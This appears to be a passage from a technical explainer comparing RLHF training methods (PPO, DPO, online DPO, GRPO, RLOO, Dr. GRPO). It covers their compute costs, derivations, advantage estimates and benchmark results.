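$$\text{PPO: } t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{ReMax: } 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{train}}$$

ReMax generates a greedy answer as well as a sampled one, so it is faster than PPO only when generating the extra answer takes less time than training PPO's value model. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) compared the two methods on eight A100s. In one configuration, ReMax used less memory than PPO (26.9 GB per GPU versus 41.4 GB), but its steps took longer (44 seconds versus 23). In another, ReMax was about 6% faster.

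Two papers from 2026 measured how much memory or time training the critic takes with current software. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, freezing the critic cut peak memory by 27% and step time by 19%. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, sampling 1,024 answers of up to 5,120 tokens per step. Freezing the critic cut the step from 582 to 421 seconds, or 28%, while the sum of the memory for their models falls by 44%. The gap between the memory and time savings widens with longer answers. If generation takes 80% of a step, removing the critic can't save more than 20% of the time, but the memory saving from the models stays the same.

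### Extra samples in place of a critic

Researchers who train without a critic often use the memory saved to sample more answers to each prompt. Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with 64 answers per prompt. A critic of the same size would have needed 224 GB of memory.

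Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of one multiplies generation by 64 if the number of prompts stays fixed. If the total stays fixed at 1,024 rollouts per step, the compute is about the same, but each step covers 16 prompts instead of 1,024. PPO runs can also sample groups of answers, and the one in *Unlocking the Critic* sampled eight per prompt.

Extra sampling can shorten training even when it slows each step, so step time alone is a poor basis for comparing methods. VinePPO replaces the critic with additional answers sampled from intermediate points in each solution. Its steps were up to five times slower than PPO's for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, and reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger.

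### Generating and training at the same time

Ordinary PPO alternates between generating answers and training on them. If the two steps run on separate GPUs, one group is always idle. Asynchronous training keeps both groups in use by generating new answers while training on the previous batch.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested this on eight H100s with an 8-billion-parameter chat model. One GPU generated answers and the other seven trained the model. Running both steps at the same time, rather than in turn, cut the total time by 38%, and both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. On grade-school maths with a 1-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 218 to 129 minutes. The researchers call this 68% faster, which is a 41% cut in total time, the measure used for the chat model. They acknowledge that well-optimized synchronous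 software would probably beat their set-up.

These runs used an online version of DPO, partly because PPO tolerated old answers less well. PPO's win rate fell when Noukhovitch and colleagues took more update steps on each batch of answers, although two steps worked about as well as one. Staying one batch behind may therefore be safe for PPO, but longer delays are riskier. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when answers are very old, a few of them dominate each update in REINFORCE and GRPO.

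PipelineRL, a later system, sends new weights to the generating GPUs while they are partway through answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It reached about the same final accuracy as generating a large batch and then training on it, but used less compute because the GPUs spent less time idle. Letting the trainer get up to eight steps ahead worked best. The tests used an algorithm without a critic, so PPO might need a different limit.

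### From GPU-hours to dollars

The PPO run in *Unlocking the Critic* took 388 A100 GPU-hours for 300 steps, or 48.5 hours on eight GPUs. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives an October 2026 price of $1.38 per hour to rent an A100 from Massed Compute. At that price the run costs $535, less than 540 human labels at $1 each.

Training can cost much more, as in some published runs without a critic. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with their ScaleRL recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, a newer type of GPU. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists GB200s from $6.22 per hour. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 per hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. The table uses the transaction price for the last two runs.

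| Run | Parameters | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO in *Unlocking the Critic* | 4 billion | 388 | $1.38 | $535 |
| One ScaleRL test run | 8 billion | 16,000 | $6.22 | $99,500 |
| Longest 8-billion ScaleRL run | 8 billion | 100,000 | $6.22 | $622,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 100,000 | $2.74 | $274,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, additional training | 32 billion | 113,000 | $2.74 | $309,000 |

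The ScaleRL figures are probably low because they use the lowest listed price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the closely related B200 at $9.52 per hour, which would raise the cost of the longest run to $952,000.

Small runs can be cheap. *PocketRL* (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model costs $24.79 on one H100 or $7.01 on one RTX 5090, a gaming card. The method compresses gradients to save memory, and the paper projects both costs from ten updates.

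### Tuning and failed runs

The final run usually accounts for a small part of the total compute. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. At that ratio, developing the recipe for the $535 run would cost $5,350 to $53,500. The ScaleRL study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, four times as many as its longest run.

PPO costs more to tune because it has more settings. The ReMax paper lists four that its own method doesn't need: the clipping limit, GAE's $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. Trying two alternatives to each default, one setting at a time, takes nine runs, or about $4,800 at $535 each. Testing every combination of three values takes 81 runs, or about $43,000. Shorter test runs reduce the cost but can miss late failures. In the ScaleRL study, some designs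 became unstable only after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, when a run has already cost about $25,000.

Hardware problems and evaluation take time too. According to the Olmo 3 team, quoted by Lambert, the final reinforcement learning runs for their original 32-billion-parameter Think model took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems. Published costs rarely include runs that failed completely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked.

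### Software for coordinating the models

Generation and training run fastest in different programs. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the generation library vLLM generated text 12 times faster than the training library they compared it with. A PPO system therefore has to copy new weights to the generator after each update, pass the answers to the reward model, reference model and critic, and collect the results for training. Small differences between the two programs' token probabilities can also make training unstable.

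Open-source systems such as verl and OpenRLHF do this work. They typically combine a generation engine such as vLLM with a separate training engine that splits large models across GPUs (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). They also make it easier to change methods. The verl commands in *SPPO* (2026) contain more than twenty settings, only one of which selects how to compute advantages. A team can therefore compare PPO with a critic-free method without building a second system, although the other settings may still need tuning.

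*ReMA* (2025) used OpenRLHF on one machine with eight A100s. It combined vLLM with ZeRO-2 and gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them. Even so, to save resources, it used a method without a critic.

The choice of system can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. With the same training method and RTX 5090, a run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 9.5 hours in PocketRL's software and 17.4 hours in TRL, another open-source library. TRL generated answers faster but spent more time training and copying weights. ReaL moves model weights between GPUs from one phase to the next so that each phase can use a suitable layout. In tests with DPO, GRPO and ReMax on 16 machines, this raised throughput by an average of 87% over a fixed rule-of-thumb layout.

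Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can speed up training further. Chen and colleagues reached up to 1.5 times the usual training throughput, but switching to 8 bits without other changes made their GRPO runs produce garbled text, usually after about 100 steps. They fixed this by adjusting the clipping limits during training. They did not test PPO with a critic, whose predictions might also suffer from the lower precision.

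## Choosing between PPO and DPO

DPO costs much less than PPO and needs much less software, because it trains on labelled pairs of answers in much the same way as ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods start from the same objective, but PPO has scored higher in several comparisons. Much of its lead seems to come from training on answers the model generates during training, which some versions of DPO also do.

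### From PPO's objective to the DPO loss

The derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, begins with the optimal policy for PPO's objective, this time as an exact equation:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. There are far too many answers to compute it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

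$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

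In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, no critic and no sampling during training. Because the answers in the training data are fixed, a team can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model.

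At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the score gap becomes $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69) \approx 0.14$ and the loss falls to 0.63. This gap corresponds to a predicted probability of only 53% that labellers will pick the chosen answer. To match an 88% preference, the gap must reach 2, which requires multiplying the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by $e^{20}$.

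DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Halving the chosen answer's probability and quartering the rejected one's lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen answer's probability alone. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may have no labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that the chosen answers in their dataset became less likely in every kind of run they tracked, and that the drop was largest in offline training.

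### Answers that no pair covers

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that these unlabelled answers are DPO's main weakness. They prove that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO can't find. The first part follows from DPO's derivation. If PPO finds the exact optimum for a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, the policy's log-ratios reproduce that model's score gaps, so its DPO loss is also as low as possible. Any policy PPO finds by exploiting an error in that reward model is therefore a possible result of DPO too.

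For the second half, they give an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO can favor a response that never appears in the preference data. Suppose the data only shows that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$, and the reference model gives those two responses equal probability and a third, $y_3$, zero. If the trained policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is at its minimum when $b$ is 0, even if $a$ is only 0.1 and $y_3$ gets the other 0.9. PPO can't produce that policy because its optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so $y_3$ stays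 at zero.

The example depends on the reference model giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it instead gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly. The reward model has no label for $y_3$ either, so it might wrongly score it above $y_1$. If it scores $y_3$ higher by 0.61 and $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's optimum makes $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$, the same ratio as in DPO's bad policy. More generally, if the reference model gives every answer some probability, any policy $\pi$ is the optimum for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. PPO can therefore produce any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, given some reward model that fits the pairs equally well. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so the second half of the theorem doesn't distinguish the two methods in practice.

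PPO and DPO differ in how training treats unlabelled answers. When PPO makes such an answer more likely, it also starts to sample it, so the reward model and the KL penalty apply to it. DPO never samples the answer, so its loss can't respond to the increase in probability. Xu and colleagues tested this with tiny networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

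### PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks, starting with HH-RLHF and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would still arise about one time in five. Human judges gave a similar result, with 45% for PPO, 29% for DPO and 26% ties.

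The study also tested iterated DPO. In each round, the latest model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This brought DPO closer to PPO, but PPO still won by 36 to 28 in GPT-4 evaluations and by 38 to 33 in human evaluations.

The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Models not used in training scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

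| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of example answers | 41.6% | -2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | -4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | -1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | -2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | -2.96 |
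| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The paper's main comparison, 99.5% for PPO against 95.8% for DPO, understates the difference. DPO needed extra fine-tuning and two rounds of filtering to reach 95.8%, while PPO started from the Alpaca model and used all the preference pairs. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful.

Filtering the preference pairs can hurt PPO too. With both filters, PPO's helpfulness fell to -8.04 because the remaining pairs trained the reward model only on safety, and the policy often refused to answer.

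The largest differences were on programming problems, where tests supplied the reward. The table gives the share of problems solved by versions of Code Llama. APPS allows five attempts per problem. For each CodeContests problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, and up to ten that pass the public tests are then run on the hidden tests.

| Test | Parameters | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
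| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPS, introductory | 7 billion | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory | 13 billion | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory | 34 billion | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition | 34 billion | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 34 billion | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly worse with PPO than with fine-tuning alone at all three difficulty levels of APPS, possibly because a weak model writes too few passing programs for PPO to reinforce.

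DPO scored 0% because, after one pass over the data, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model hadn't written. A separate test on APPS suggests that DPO does worse when the training programs differ from what the model would write. DPO averaged 12.8% with a 13-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on similar programs, but 0.24% with the pretrained model. PPO scored 15.1% with the fine-tuned model and 13.8% with the pretrained one.

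The coding comparison also gave PPO more information. PPO made 16 passes over the problems and ran the tests on each new program, while DPO made one pass over fixed pairs. Iterated DPO also ran the tests on the model's own programs, but on only five per problem. When none of the five passed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which brought back some of the mismatch.

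### Why PPO had looked weak

Earlier evidence had favoured DPO. In the original DPO paper's test on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. The largest model in the DPO paper had 6 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues trace much of PPO's poor reputation to its settings. They began with a basic version that used a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another:

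| Settings | HH-RLHF score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

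Advantage normalization subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the reward's scale no longer determines the size of the update. In these runs, a program received a reward of 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Normalization produced 20 of the 26 points gained on introductory problems, but this only brought PPO back to the level of the fine-tuned model.

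Larger batches then raised it above that level. The researchers used batches of 512 rollouts by default. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no passing program about 53% of the time, so the update has no successful example to learn from. With 512 rollouts, this happens about 0.6% of the time.

The last change replaces the fixed reference model with a running average of the policy's recent weights. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but no longer keeps it close to its starting point. This is safer when the reward comes from tests than when it comes from a learned reward model, because a policy has more ways to exploit a learned score.

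The settings made little difference on dialogue, where even basic PPO scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterated DPO. Bad settings can explain PPO's failures on code, but this ablation doesn't explain why PPO lost the earlier comparison on summaries.

On dialogue, PPO was more sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO. Its score fell from 0.718 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.629 at $\beta = 0.2$, while DPO's stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 across the values tried. PPO's lowest score was still above DPO's highest. All the PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so PPO's lead did not come from bootstrapping with the critic.

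### How much fresh answers explain

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and in where their answers come from, so a direct comparison can't show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the answers. Their loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target.

An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled all the preference pairs in place of people. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a second preference model, which then labelled the policy's new answers during training. Both versions therefore started with the same preference information.

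The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, even though the researchers had tuned the settings only for the offline version. The gap in peak win rate was clearest for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

To find out why online training did better, the researchers saved every pair of answers from an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the order was random, most of the advantage disappeared, except on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. On most tasks, the online version therefore did better more because each answer came from a policy close to the one learning from it than because its answers were varied.

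Offline training on pairs of answers from the final online policy barely improved the starting model, even though that policy was much stronger. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. A team using DPO should therefore be careful about buying pairs of polished answers from a stronger model, because the policy may learn little from comparisons between answers it would rarely write.

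The offline policies were also better at identifying the preferred answer in a pair (60–70% accuracy, compared with less than 50% for the online policies), but they wrote worse answers. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on HH-RLHF, where DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving after its win rate had begun to fall. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to decide when to stop a DPO run.

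Tang and colleagues used small, older models and simulated preferences, and did not test PPO itself. The difference narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They varied how often DPO switched to answers from the latest policy, and compared the results with GRPO. A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model scored the rest. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a model as the judge, in this case a version of GPT-4.

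| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

For these tasks, training on fresh answers mattered much more than the choice of loss. Switching from offline DPO to online DPO, which samples new answers during training, raised the AlpacaEval score by 30 points. Switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered it by 8, but on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4. Offline DPO also used the model's own answers, sampled before training began, so mismatched data can't explain why it did worse.

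Generating new answers every 100 training steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as generating them every step. A team can therefore generate answers in large batches, which is easier to run efficiently than PPO's constant alternation between generating and training.

The maths results also make it less likely that the DPO loss itself caused iterated DPO to fail on code. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues used outside solutions for some such problems. But code and maths may differ in other ways. The GRPO runs also used neither a critic nor repeated updates on the same answers, so they can't show how PPO would have performed.

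Online DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity because it has to sample answers during training and needs a reward model, a judge or a program to label them. It remains simpler than PPO only in that it doesn't need a critic or the settings that come with one.

### Coverage and model capacity

*The Importance of Online Data* analyses the difference through coverage, which is how well the labelled answers represent those a policy might write. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data has global coverage, meaning it represents every answer any policy could give. Online RLHF needs only local coverage, of policies reasonably close to the reference model. This generalises the three-answer example and doesn't require a probability of exactly zero. No practical dataset has global coverage of ordinary language, so the guarantee for DPO rarely applies, though DPO can still work well without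 it.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both PPO and DPO performed worse when the training data had less coverage. Training on only one part of HH-RLHF cut PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.532.

PPO and DPO can also perform differently because of what the reward model and the policy can each represent. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly but the policy is too limited to represent the ideal policy, PPO can still search for the best policy available, while DPO has to fit the preferences using a policy that can't express them. If the reward model is weaker than the policy, PPO optimizes a faulty score, and DPO may do better. When both models have the same limits, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and ordinary RLHF.

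If only a few features determine the true reward, a separate reward model may also need far fewer labeled pairs than DPO to find them. Tang and colleagues' preference models did predict preferences more accurately than policies of the same size. However, in Ackermann and colleagues' simulated experiment, DPO did better than online methods when labels were scarce, so we can't choose a method for a small dataset from theory alone.

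### The case for DPO

DPO costs much less per run. By the count used earlier for PPO, it takes about 8 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (6 to train the policy and 2 to run the reference model), compared with 22 for PPO. It also skips the slow generation phase. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, estimates that PPO training costs four to eight times as much as DPO training, so the budget for one PPO run would cover DPO runs on four to eight datasets.

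Money may be better spent on trying more datasets than on PPO. The survey cites gains of 8% from better preference data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. In Ivison and colleagues' matched comparisons, PPO's average lead over DPO was only 0.7 points.

DPO also has fewer settings, because it has no clipping limit, $\lambda$ or critic, but it still needs some tuning. Lambert recalls that DPO did not become popular until months after its release in May 2023, once people had found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

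Meta's use of DPO for Llama 3 is the best-known example in favor of DPO at large scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also explored PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of how well models follow precise instructions. The paper gives no scores or settings for the PPO runs, so readers can't check whether those runs used the normalization and large batches that Xu and colleagues found important.

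Meta's process was also far from plain offline DPO. DPO removed the critic and PPO's training loop, but Meta still needed fresh preference labels in each of its six rounds and a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning.

Meta also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down. Including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta also added an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, to keep their probability from falling.

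Recent comparisons on small models show no consistent winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores for eight kinds of task, including maths, coding and writing. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94 and DPO 4.70. On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO scored 6.45 and PPO 6.23. Both times, the lower-scoring method also scored below the starting model, so using a method that doesn't suit the model can be worse than no preference training. On a third model, the two methods were 0.02 points apart.

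DPO may also be better when the policy only needs to change a little. He et al. compared it with GRPO on HH-RLHF and found that DPO had higher win rates at the same small KL divergence. This differs from Tang et al.'s result, possibly because DPO here learned directly from the human labels, while GRPO relied on a reward model's estimate of them. With more training, DPO's win rate peaked and declined, while GRPO's kept rising over the range tested.

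### Conditions that favour each method

DPO is the better first choice when a team has good preference pairs whose answers resemble the policy's own, and wants a modest change in style or helpfulness. If the answers came from other models, the team can first fine-tune the policy on the chosen answers, which raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points in Xu and colleagues' experiment. If the team can get new labels, sampling new pairs from the fine-tuned model is better.

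PPO is a stronger choice when the labelled answers cover little of what the policy will need to write and a reliable reward can score the policy's new answers. Programming problems with good tests meet these conditions, provided that the starting model already solves some of them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives similar conditions and adds that the team must have the extra compute PPO needs. PPO's exploration is less useful if the only scores come from a learned reward model that is inaccurate on new answers.

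If offline DPO stops improving, the evidence supports training DPO on fresh answers before switching to PPO. Every hundred steps or so, a team can sample new answers from the current model and rank them with a reward model it already has. DPO trained this way is also a fairer baseline for judging another team's PPO run, because PPO's advantage over offline DPO may come only from training on fresh answers.

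## Choosing between a critic and groups of samples

A team that trains on fresh answers needs an estimate of the expected reward to turn each reward into an advantage. PPO gets this estimate from a critic. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO average other rewards instead, which saves the memory a critic would use but often requires sampling several answers to each prompt.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

PPO treats each token as a separate action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, propose treating the whole answer as one action instead, because the reward model only scores finished answers. REINFORCE then follows the gradient

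$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x, y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the score minus the KL penalty for the whole answer, and $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. A simple baseline is the average reward over training so far. Subtracting it doesn't bias the update, for the same reason that subtracting the critic's prediction doesn't.

A single average is a poor baseline for any particular prompt, though. If the average is 0.5 and the model almost always fails on a hard problem, one more failure still gets an advantage of -0.5.

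REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) estimates the baseline separately for each prompt. It samples $k$ answers and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

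Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every token of the two correct answers gets an advantage of 1 and every token of the two wrong ones gets -1. The table also covers the other methods, including Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The REINFORCE values are based on an assumed average reward so far of 0.7.

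| Answer | Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | -0.7 | -0.67 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Third | 0 | -0.7 | -0.67 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |

With $k$ answers per prompt, RLOO's advantages are $k/(k-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, a difference of only 14% when $k$ is eight. They differ because Dr. GRPO includes an answer's own reward in the mean it subtracts, which makes the expected update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction.

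If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage in the group is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all four attempts 66% of the time, and if given 16 attempts, it fails them all 19% of the time. PPO can still learn from such a prompt because it compares each failure with the critic's prediction.

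GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. For each token, it adds $\beta$ times

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

which is never negative. In the earlier PPO example, the second token had a log-ratio of -0.1 and earned a small bonus of 0.01. GRPO would instead add a charge of about 0.0005 for it.

### What Dr. GRPO removes

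Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. In a group of eight with four correct answers, it is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. With seven correct answers, it is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples every advantage, and the wrong answer's advantage goes from -0.875 to -2.65. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests trying Dr. GRPO when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates.

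For very large groups, and ignoring clipping, the division is equivalent to making GRPO maximize $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small improvement on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

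The effect is limited when rewards are 0 or 1. Wei and colleagues point out that a group of up to 16 answers containing both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so dividing by it can favour one group over another by at most a factor of about two.

The reward model scores used in preference training have no such floor. If four answers score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, -1, -1 and 1, as if two were right and two wrong. A gap of 0.01 is probably noise in the reward model, but GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a clear preference. Dr. GRPO would give advantages of 0.005 and -0.005 instead.

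GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, but Dr. GRPO does not. With averaging, each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens. This weaker penalty can let answers grow longer without becoming more accurate.

The two changes alter the size of the loss as well as its balance. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that dropping the standard deviation makes the loss nearly 3 times smaller when one answer in eight is correct, while dropping the division by length makes it about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. A team that switches methods should therefore recheck its gradient clipping and learning rate.

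### The case against the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO solves a problem that language models mostly don't have. Researchers developed it for policies that start out random, where updates vary widely and one bad step can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible answers and gives most of the probability to a few tokens at each point. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected its updates to vary little enough that using a critic to reduce the variance further would do more harm than good, because the critic adds bias.

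They tested this by training Llama 7B with PPO on HH-RLHF prompts and varying only $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where PPO does no bootstrapping, and fell at each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Removing clipping made no meaningful difference. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, because the policy changed slowly between rounds.

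In the main comparisons in "Back to Basics", on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries, a plain policy gradient had a win rate 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points higher than PPO's. RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and a method that fine-tunes on the best of several samples, for every model and dataset tested.

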